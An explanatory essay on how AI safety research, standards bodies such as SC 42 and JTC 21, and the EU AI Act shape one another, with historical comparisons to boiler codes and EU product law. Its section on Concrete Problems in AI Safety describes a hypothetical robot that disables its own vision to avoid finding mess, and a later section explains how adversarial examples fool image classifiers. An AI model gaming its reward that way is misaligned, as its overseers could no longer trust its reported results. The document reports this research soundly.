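# How AI safety research, technical standards and regulation shape one another

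## How AI safety research, standards and law work and connect

AI safety is the effort to find out how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm, and to prevent it. Some harm comes from errors, as when a program that sorts job applications rejects good candidates. Some comes from misuse, and some from behaviour that developers neither intended nor noticed. Work on these problems happens in research, standards and law at the same time. Researchers look for failures and build tests for them. Standards bodies bring experts together to agree on methods and write them down. Legislatures turn some of this work into legal duties, which regulators and courts enforce.

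Legislators who want AI systems to be "accurate" need someone to work out how to measure accuracy and someone to decide which of several competing measures to use. The most developed example of this dependence is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its drafters left most of the technical detail to standards that did not yet exist.

### Three kinds of work

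Safety researchers work in universities, AI companies, non-profit organisations and, since 2023, government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. They describe how AI systems fail and develop ways to measure those failures. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Results gain acceptance without a vote, when other researchers reproduce them or adopt the method. A paper can go online within days of the last experiment.

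That speed also means that test conditions often vary from one team to the next. In November 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A reader who sees only one of the scores could draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

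Technical standards exist partly to remove that kind of doubt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law that governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The main international bodies for AI standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO*, a guide from the American member body, work on an ISO standard begins when an industry or another interested group takes the need to its national member, which contacts ISO. The committee's participating members then vote on the proposal in a three-month ballot. Under ISO's rules, a simple majority of them must approve it, and at least five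 must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group writes the draft. At the later ballots, two thirds of the participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative.

In practice, committees aim for more than two thirds, and Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, puts the usual threshold for consensus close to unanimity. He wrote as chair of JTC 21, the joint committee that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write Europe's AI standards. At the time of writing, it had more than 140 experts, with an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 more in national committees that follow its work, which made it the largest standardisation effort Europe had seen. Hallensleben argues that consensus and broad membership give a standard its legitimacy, since nobody elects the people who write it. He concedes that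 full-time specialists from large companies can steer the process more easily than academics and campaigners who fit it around other jobs.

A law needs only a majority rather than consensus, and it binds even those who voted against it. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amend and adopt them. Regulators then apply the text and courts interpret it. Unlike researchers and standards committees, lawmakers can compel compliance, but few of them have the technical knowledge to write a test procedure, and any procedure they did write would be slow to change.

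### One hiring tool, two error rates

A hypothetical example illustrates the division of labour. A company sells a program that reads job applications and rejects some of them. Researchers test the program on 2,000 applicants whom experienced recruiters have judged suitable, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. It wrongly rejects 40 people from group A and 90 from group B, error rates of 4% and 9%.

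Research can show that the gap is real. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the researchers had found the same percentages with only 100 people in each group, the interval would have run from about −2 to 12 points, and the gap might have been due to chance. Further experiments might trace the cause, perhaps to a shortage of group B applications in the training data.

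Arithmetic alone cannot settle whether the gap is too large, because two correct calculations give different impressions. Group B's error rate is 2.25 times the other group's, but the ratio between the shares of suitable applicants who get through, 91% and 96%, is 0.95, which looks close to equal treatment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) points to an existing American test for employment discrimination, the four-fifths rule. It compares the rates at which employers select people from different groups and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Applied to these suitable applicants, the rule would not flag a problem, since 0.95 is above that threshold.

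A standard could settle the method by defining a wrongful rejection, requiring at least 1,000 suitable applicants from each group, naming the ratio of error rates as the measure and setting 1.25 as the limit. The tool would then fail, and any competent laboratory that repeated the test should reach the same verdict. But choosing 1.25 is a value judgement, although it looks technical, and the Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that industry-led committees have the legitimacy to make such judgements alone. Some committees do not make them. One CEN-CENELEC project on the trustworthiness of AI, for example, offered only "example metrics".

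The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so a company must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy before it sells a hiring tool. Equality law also applies, and a court could find that the tool discriminates even if it had passed the test in a technical standard.

Without the research, nobody knows about the gap, and the standards committee has no measure to adopt. Without the standard, the company reports 0.95, the regulator responds with 2.25, and a judge has to choose between the two figures years later. Without the law, the company can go on selling the tool even if everyone agrees that it fails.

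### What lawmakers can do with a standard

A voluntary standard has legal force only if a law, a regulator or a court gives it some. European product law does this through the presumption of conformity. *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, applies that presumption to AI. It concerns harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has published a standard's reference, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets whichever of the Act's requirements the standard covers. The Commission, in its published answers to common questions about AI standards, says this shifts the burden of proof to the public authority, which must show that a system it doubts does not conform. A company may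 ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, at its own expense and risk.

Incorporation by reference is more direct: a legislator or regulator names a standard in the legal text, and following it can become compulsory. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration often does this with standards from the American National Standards Institute, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, and often amends its rules to name newer editions. It has to amend them because a reference to a dated edition doesn't update when the committee publishes a new one. A country can also write the technical text itself, without a standards body. The US federal standard for children's car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers should wash the dummies' clothes.

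A safe harbour protects a company from liability after something has gone wrong, or gives it a defence, if the company followed a named standard or framework. Even where no statute provides a safe harbour, a court may treat a standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. But the protection has limits, and the Ada Lovelace Institute draws a comparison with medical malpractice trials, where expert witnesses testify about reasonable conduct and a doctor who followed the standard can still lose.

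"State of the art" clauses name no document. Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the Act's requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty can become stricter as methods improve, without an amendment, but a company cannot look up what it must do. Standards, published research and competitors' practice all become evidence of what the clause requires, and "generally acknowledged" presumably excludes a method that appeared last month. For the hiring tool, such a clause would rule out a test that the whole field had abandoned, but it would not settle the choice between 0.95 and 2.25 while specialists still disagreed.

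### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explains in its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards. One AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has now completed the entire European process.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, with people responsible for each. The Act specifies what the procedures must cover but not what makes a procedure good.

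The Commission must next consult the standards bodies, publicly funded stakeholder groups and a committee of member states. It then issues a standardisation request, which sets the required content and a deadline. The standards bodies have one month to accept or refuse, and only representatives of the national bodies may make that decision. The Commission made its first request for AI in May 2023, fourteen months before the Act was published, and replaced it in 2025. According to the Commission's text for the new request, CEN and CENELEC had accepted the old one and work was under way. The new request covers ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

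The experts of JTC 21, who join through their national standards bodies, draft the standards. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote, and explain what the law requires. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found faults, including in how detailed the technical requirements were. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI, because the Commission judged that it rested on a different idea of risk. Management standards usually deal with risk to an organisation's objectives, while the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Outsiders see little of the drafting, and in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

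A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, when anyone with an interest can comment. The enquiry on the quality management standard opened on 30 October 2025, according to *prEN 18286*, a catalogue entry by the standards retailer iTeh. National bodies then accept or reject the final text in a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to a later iTeh entry, *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard in support of the Act.

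A standard does not gain legal effect just because a standards body publishes it. The Commission still has to assess whether it meets the law's requirements. For some laws the Commission hires outside consultants to do this, but Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* notes that for the AI Act the Commission chose to do the work itself. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which, for example, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. If a standard falls short, the Commission can withhold citation and consider writing its own technical requirements, called common specifications.

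EN 18286 passed, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. An annex maps each clause to the part of the AI Act it covers, and the presumption of conformity applies only to those parts. The EU's Court of Justice treats a cited standard as part of EU law. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission may restrict or withdraw its citation.

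From October 2026, the seller of the hiring tool could therefore gain a presumption that it has proper procedures for testing and managing data. That presumption would not settle the question about 4% and 9%, because accuracy and data quality are separate items in the request. The European bodies have missed the deadlines for much of that work, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the high-risk duties themselves.

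### What research gets in return

Each of those ten areas also raises questions that need research. The request called for standards on the "representativeness" of datasets and the "robustness" of models when, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observed, it was unclear whether representativeness was a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. A committee can negotiate a definition, but developing a test that works takes research. A legal duty to be robust therefore creates demand for research into how to measure robustness.

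EU law provides some money and channels for this. The 2012 regulation lets the Union pay for research, laboratory work and trials in which several laboratories run the same test and compare results. It also directs the Commission's research facilities to give the standards bodies scientific advice. The Joint Research Centre did so in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which set out the characteristics the Centre expected of the coming standards. A separate programme, StandICT, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts who work on digital standards of all kinds. The average of about €8,000 each could help a university researcher attend meetings but would hardly pay for experiments.

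Law can also provide access to AI models that funding cannot. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may demand access to a general-purpose AI model, one able to do many different tasks, in order to evaluate it. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Otherwise, researchers outside the companies have only the access that developers choose to grant.

### How fast each one moves

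A typical international standard takes about three years to write from scratch, according to IMSM, a consultancy. An older ISO planning sheet has a default track of three years and an accelerated track of two. The sheet lists maximum times for each stage, so three years is a normal schedule, not a measured average.

The AI Act took 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication in July 2024. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during that time, and that the Act will not take full effect until 2028. EN 18286 took slightly longer, at 41 months from the first request to citation, although Hallensleben held that standards committees can often work somewhat faster than legislators. The comparison is a bit unfair to JTC 21, whose experts spent the first 14 of those months writing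 for a law that was still changing. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to make the European standards system faster, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

AI models changed far more quickly than either. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, a model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. If a committee had started a standard for such tests in March 2026, it would publish it in 2029 on ISO's default schedule.

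The scores show how quickly models' abilities are changing, but not how quickly safety researchers are coming to understand the models. Not every standard goes out of date at that rate. A clause that requires a company to keep records and report serious incidents holds up well whatever the models can do, while one that names a benchmark and a pass mark could be out of date before the vote on it closes. Hallensleben wrote in January 2025 that committees normally start once research in a field has reached some maturity and stability. At that time, JTC 21 had no project specific to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. He thought the abilities of large models might have begun to level off, but they had not, and a committee that waits for that may wait a long time. It could instead standardise procedures first, as EN 18286 does, and leave benchmarks and pass marks for later.

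## What earlier technologies showed about order and speed, 1905 to 2016

People argued about the right order for research, standards and law long before anyone applied the question to AI. They drew on evidence from technologies such as steam boilers, food additives, nuclear power and nanotechnology, and the order differed from case to case.

### How American boilers got their rules

A steam boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel, and if the metal fails, the sudden release of pressure can wreck the building. Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the nineteenth century, according to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, but few drew attention beyond the towns where they happened. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* dates the society's boiler testing code to 1884. The code gave engineers a common way to run boiler trials, but it did not require anyone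 to build safer boilers.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The factory collapsed, and burning coals started fires fed by gas from broken pipes. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) recounts that C. E. Roberts, a manager at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, saw no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". If he was right, more care by the factory's staff would not have prevented the explosion. Safety depended on how makers built boilers and how much pressure owners allowed in them.

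Massachusetts passed an act on the operation and inspection of steam boilers in 1907, and a five-man Board of Boiler Rules published the state's boiler laws in 1908. The board's first rules filled only three pages. They limited cast-iron systems to 25 pounds per square inch and covered details such as plugs and rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Manufacturers complained of "needless government interference", and ASME helped overcome their resistance, according to Ahern's history. ASME's own accounts differ on whether the state or the society set up the board, but only the legislature could make the board's rules compulsory.

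In 1911 ASME's president, Edward D. Meier, proposed a national boiler code. Meier also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' trade association, which made him part of the industry that had resisted the Massachusetts rules. The sources do not record his motives, but a company that sells in several states has an obvious reason to prefer one rulebook to many. According to ASME, manufacturers, users and government agencies all took part in the work. The committee's chairman, John A. Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 small pages. States then wrote the code into law, and eventually 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province adopted parts of it.

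Engineers had therefore acted first on testing, but the first safety rules came from a legislature. The Massachusetts law gave manufacturers a reason to want a common code, and it gave the ASME committee a working text and a chairman who knew that text. Research came after the code as well as before it, since ASME credits the code with encouraging cooperative research among industrial groups.

ASME's boiler code appeared ten years after the Brockton explosion and more than a century after steam engines came into use. People died because of the delay, but boilers changed slowly enough for a committee to keep the code up to date. By 2001 it had grown to more than 16,000 pages. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding, but ASME publishes the code, and better steel and insurers' inspections presumably contributed to that record.

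### Why Europe moved technical detail out of its laws

European governments developed their own combination of law and standards mainly because of trade. The European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, had abolished customs duties between its members, but each country still had its own technical rules for machines and electrical goods, so a product could be legal in one country and illegal in another. The European Commission (1980) warned that several governments seemed tempted to use such rules to close off their own markets.

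The Community's first remedy was to write detailed laws for one product at a time, which was slow partly because every government had to agree to each text. Two developments suggested a faster approach. The Low Voltage Directive of 1973 set safety objectives for electrical equipment and relied on standards for the detail. Then, in the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, the Court of Justice held that a country could not normally keep out goods that another member state allowed on sale, unless it had a good reason such as protecting health. The Community could now concentrate its common laws on matters where such reasons existed.

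The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) turned these ideas into general policy. It cited an "urgent need" to address technical barriers to trade and the uncertainty they caused for businesses. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains that Community laws would harmonise only essential safety requirements and other requirements in the general interest. Standards bodies would supply the rest, by the route that EN 18286 later took. In June 1985 the Commission published a plan of more than 300 measures to create a single market by 1992, according to its *Completing the Internal Market* (1989). It could hardly have met that deadline if ministers had negotiated the details of every product.

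The first New Approach law, in 1987, covered simple pressure vessels, such as tanks for compressed air. Engineers had decades of experience with these vessels, and a European committee could start by reconciling existing national standards. The New Approach made technical details easier to update, because a committee could revise a standard without changing the law. But it depended on experts already knowing roughly what a good standard would contain, which was more likely for air tanks than for a technology that researchers were still learning to test.

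### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, society can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", because companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it. Genus and Stirling quote his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

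Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. In practice that meant keeping alternatives available, building many small units instead of a few very large ones and avoiding high fixed costs. He also distrusted heavy reliance on a few experts. Genus and Stirling recall what he called the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Research came before the limit for safe exposure, in the textbook order, but Kehoe dominated that research and his mistaken findings led to an erroneous limit.

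*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, raises a serious objection to the dilemma. It argues that industrial democracies have controlled many risks that the strictest version of the dilemma implies they could not. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process may emit a pollutant that chemists already understand, and regulators can then act without knowing everything about the process. Boilers are arguably another example, since engineers knew that high pressure could burst weak metal even if they could not find every defect.

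In other cases regulators know less but have more control. Nuclear power stations and airliners are so complicated that nobody can list every way they might fail. But relatively few organisations run them, and engineers can add several layers of protection. The article compares about 4,000 projected cancer deaths from the Chernobyl disaster with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. But it adds that a few decades with few deaths cannot prove that a rare catastrophe is unlikely.

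The dilemma holds better for harms that arise in ways nobody had suspected. Chlorofluorocarbons were already common in refrigerators and spray cans when researchers discovered in the 1970s that they destroyed the ozone layer. Technologies with vague boundaries are also hard to control, and the article names artificial intelligence as one. A law aimed at everything called "AI" may cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones, or developers may avoid it with a small technical change. Waiting to regulate is reasonable only if the harm builds gradually and people can reverse it.

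### The pacing problem

In 2011 the American legal scholar Gary Marchant set out the pacing problem in a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that many laws assume technology and science will stand still, and that the institutions that could update those laws are slowing down.

In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set increasingly strict duties for states with too much ozone in their air. It tied those duties to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour, but the Act also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency replaced the limit in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. A similar problem had arisen earlier in food law. A 1958 clause banned any additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances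 were rare. They soon found that around half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused, and Congress did not change the rule until 1996.

Careful drafting can prevent only some of this. Bennett Moses, who studies law and technological change, examined "technology-neutral" drafting, which avoids naming particular devices or methods. She concluded that it could treat existing technologies fairly but could not cope with continuing change, which required institutions able to adjust the rules. Congress wrote a number into the statute even though it had such an institution in the Environmental Protection Agency.

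Marchant's claim that institutions are slowing down faces a serious empirical objection. American lawyers call the supposed slowdown "ossification", meaning that agencies must do so much analysis and consultation, and defend so much in court, that they can barely make rules. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) tested this with data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006, and found that agencies issued a sizeable number of rules relatively quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed up some rules, although the effect might fade or reverse when a proposal had been pending for a long time. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) covered 1950 to 1990 and again found only weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem.

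Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, disputed the Yackees' methods, data and choice of period, and held that nothing in their 2012 study undermined the ossification thesis. Counting finished rules has an obvious weakness, because it leaves out rules that agencies never attempted. Still, the Yackees' results make it hard to say that American rulemaking as a whole was coming to a halt. They don't address the other half of the pacing problem, the speed of technology. An agency that works as fast as it did in 1983 can still fall behind a technology that moves faster.

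Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, rejected the idea of a race between law and technology. If technology drove legal change, she reasoned, the same invention should cause similar legal problems and responses wherever it arrived. She compared the reception of printing presses, cameras, computers and drones in different places and periods and found no such pattern. Governments made political choices about what counted as new and what needed a rule. On her account, the absence of a law may reflect a decision to leave an industry alone, and faster procedures would not change that decision.

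### What surveys of German researchers and companies found

Neither theory deals much with standards, which the German economist Knut Blind has long studied. Blind and Gauch (2009), in *Research and standardisation in nanotechnology*, examined which kinds of standard help at each stage of research. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, was then a young field. In their model, basic research benefits from standard terminology, so that laboratories know they are discussing the same thing. Applied research needs standard measurements and tests to make results comparable. Standards for quality and compatibility matter more as companies develop and sell products.

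Blind and Gauch then surveyed people involved in German nanotechnology research and called the results a first empirical validation of the model. *Research and Standardisation*, a set of teaching slides, reproduces a version of the model in which research results feed into standards and standards feed back into research, with barriers in each direction. Germany ran into those barriers in nanotechnology, where it had an excellent research position but failed to turn it into a leading role in standardisation, while other countries and international bodies started early.

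The survey recorded the opinions of participants in one field and one country, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect on research. Even so, Blind and Gauch's model helps explain the trouble with unsettled terms such as "representativeness" in the Commission's request to JTC 21. In the model's terms, the committee had to write late-stage standards before the early-stage ones were ready. The model cannot be used to determine how long each stage should last for AI. AI models also change while a committee debates how to measure them, unlike nanoparticles.

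In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017) studied innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a company gets for the resources it puts in. Their data came from the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which asks European companies about their innovation activities. In markets with little uncertainty, formal standards were associated with lower efficiency and regulation with higher efficiency. In highly uncertain markets, both associations were reversed.

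The researchers based their expectations on two ideas, information asymmetry and regulatory capture. When a market is hard to predict, a regulator usually knows less about it than the companies do and is more likely to choose the wrong rule. Company experts help write standards, so standards can draw on their knowledge. In a settled market, those experts know exactly which requirements would protect their employers' products, and they may find a regulator harder to influence than a standards body.

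The AI market is highly uncertain, but the study doesn't establish that standards should come now and regulation later. It measures innovation efficiency, not safety, and the Massachusetts boiler rules could have been worth having even if they made manufacturers less efficient. A company survey can also miss harm to people outside the company, such as applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects. The comparison between standards and regulation also doesn't fit the AI Act neatly, because the Act gives standards legal effect and companies meet the two together.

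The Innovation Research Caucus's *Standards and Innovation* (2025), a review of empirical studies, concludes that standards support gradual improvement in mature industries but may restrict radical innovation and efficiency in volatile markets, where Blind and colleagues found that standards helped. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* suggests that the studies may conflict because researchers often do not specify how mature a technology was when its standards were introduced. It found many warnings about standardising or regulating too early or too late, but no systematic research on how the timing affects innovation.

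## From first AI safety papers to a draft law resting on standards, 2016 to 2021

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers set out an agenda for AI safety, ISO and IEC founded a committee for AI standards, and the European Commission proposed a general law on AI. They mostly worked separately, but some research results reached the draft law.

### A research agenda about accidents

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed five safety problems they considered ready for experiments. The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for cleaning, or switch off its own vision so that it would find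 no mess. Its owners could not check everything it threw away. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while learning to mop, or take habits from the office to a factory floor where they were dangerous.

For the last problem, distributional shift, researchers were then far from a test that a regulator could use. Suppose that 1% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser have a strong accent, but 50% of its users do. Engineers can estimate how well it will work by counting each accented recording 50 times and each of the others about half a time. In general, the weight for an input x is q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is how common the input was in training and q(x) is how common it is in use. The estimate then depends heavily on a few recordings. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes, which Amodei and colleagues called very strong and untestable. If that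 assumption is wrong, the system can fail without anyone noticing.

Amodei and colleagues mentioned security, fairness and policy only in a short list of related topics. Little of their agenda appears in the Commission's 2021 draft. Both texts use the word "oversight", but the researchers meant giving a system enough feedback while it learns, and the Commission meant letting people supervise a finished product. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the researchers' five problems to real cases and highlighted difficulties that such lists of problems leave out.

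### The founding of SC 42

At a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, decided to create a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. No AI law prompted the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that this work began before most countries had an AI strategy, and that companies wanted a coherent approach whatever governments did.

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, and one of its first disputes was over whether it could address AI's effects on society. The body that supervises ISO's technical work had excluded "societal concerns" from SC 42's programme. According to the committee history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the members replied that the term was very broad and asked for the exclusion to be removed. A year later they approved a project on ethical and societal concerns.

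In October 2018 the committee set up a working group on trustworthiness and gave it three projects, on bias, trustworthiness in general and the robustness of neural networks. All three were to be technical reports, which describe a subject but set no requirements. In April 2019 another working group replaced five competing definitions of "artificial intelligence" with one. Blind and Gauch had recommended roughly this order for nanotechnology, with shared terms first, then tests, then requirements.

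### Cihon's case for international standards

In April 2019 Peter Cihon, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to interest AI safety researchers in work on standards. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) worried that countries competing for AI companies would regulate them too lightly. He argued that international standards could spread safe practices without a new treaty or agency, because world trade rules already push governments towards such standards, public buyers ask for them, and multinational companies impose them on suppliers.

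Cihon's best example was ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's environmental impact. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Those figures show that companies will pay to follow a voluntary standard, but they don't measure how much pollution it prevented. Cihon conceded that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

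He also saw why safety would be harder to standardise than Wi-Fi. A manufacturer gains from following the Wi-Fi standard because its devices then work with everyone else's. A safety standard mostly benefits other people, so someone has to reward or enforce compliance. Standards for basic research would be hardest, since customers don't buy the research process and the trade rules don't cover it.

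Cihon found the leading AI laboratories "conspicuously absent" from the committees and urged them to join. He also suggested that the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups, become an official liaison, and SC 42 made it one that October. But the committee had decided in April 2018 to approach the Partnership, a year before his paper, so he deserves little credit for the liaison. Companies can now seek certification under SC 42's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, much as they do under ISO 14001.

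### Why the Commission treated AI as a product

The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. According to its *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), AI could bring large benefits, but certain systems created new risks. Officials considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. They chose binding requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest.

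Product-safety law suited that choice. The EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market gave the proposal a legal basis. AI was becoming a component of medical devices and machines that already had to pass European safety procedures, and member states had authorities to police them. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product laws.

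Another reason was that AI was, as the Commission wrote in the proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum*, "a fast evolving family of technologies". The Commission left the "precise technical solutions" to standards, other specifications or the provider's own engineering, as it had done for other products since 1985. But most of the earlier product laws dealt with physical injury, and this one also had to protect fundamental rights such as equal treatment. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that standards and fundamental rights seem at first sight to belong to "very different conceptual spheres".

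The European standards bodies had run a focus group on AI since December 2018, and on 3 March 2021, seven weeks before the draft law was proposed, they announced a joint technical committee, JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gave the committee the task of supporting EU legislation and adopting suitable international standards, including SC 42's. The committee started work on 1 June.

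CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (March 2022) warned that the application of the Act would "heavily depend" on harmonised standards, which had to be ready by the end of 2024. That left less than three years, and the plan said a European standard usually takes three to five. The committee considered quicker kinds of document, which take 12 to 18 months, but it missed the deadline.

### Adversarial examples and Article 15

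An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an AI model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. They found such changes for every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks trained separately, so an attacker might not need access to the target network.

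A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A simple model might multiply each number in an image by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker raises each number by a tiny amount ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, every change increases the total, which rises by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the total rises by about 10.5, even though no single change is visible.

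The researchers argued that neural networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this simple model for the same trick to work. Their method computes how the model's error changes with each input number, then moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the error. In their best-known example, a network classified an image as a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after an invisible change, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Training on altered images of handwritten digits cut one network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, which would still be far too high for a safety-critical product.

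SC 42 took up robustness in 2018. It planned to publish the overview, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, in August 2019, then postponed it to May 2020, and published it in 2021, according to Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a data sheet from Luxembourg. A second part, on formal methods, went to a ballot of members after October 2019 and came out in 2023. Formal methods can prove that a network gives the same answer for every possible input within a distance ε of a given image, whereas ordinary testing only samples some of those inputs. But the proof does not cover changes larger than ε, such as an attacker's large sticker on a road sign, and mathematics cannot determine how large ε needs to be for a medical scanner. In 2023 the committee decided to ballot a third part, on statistical methods.

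Meanwhile the term had entered the draft law. Article 15 of the 2021 proposal required high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers had to take measures against "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", with "adversarial examples" in brackets. The final Act of 2024 kept the phrase almost unchanged, added "model evasion" as another name for it, and listed more attacks, including confidentiality attacks, which can extract private information from a model. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had complained in 2021 that the draft did not explicitly deal with leaks of training data. Their criticism may have contributed to this addition, but many others also commented on the draft.

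Article 15 turns the research result into a binding duty and extends it from image classifiers to high-risk systems of every kind, but leaves out the measurements. It specifies no limit on perturbation size (ε), no method of attack and no acceptable error rate. The drafters also put adversarial examples under cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks, while a separate paragraph on robustness deals with faults and errors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar line between adversarial changes and natural ones, such as a shift in the data. The provider of a medical scanner therefore has different duties for wrong diagnoses caused by noise and those caused by an attacker, though the difference may not matter to patients.

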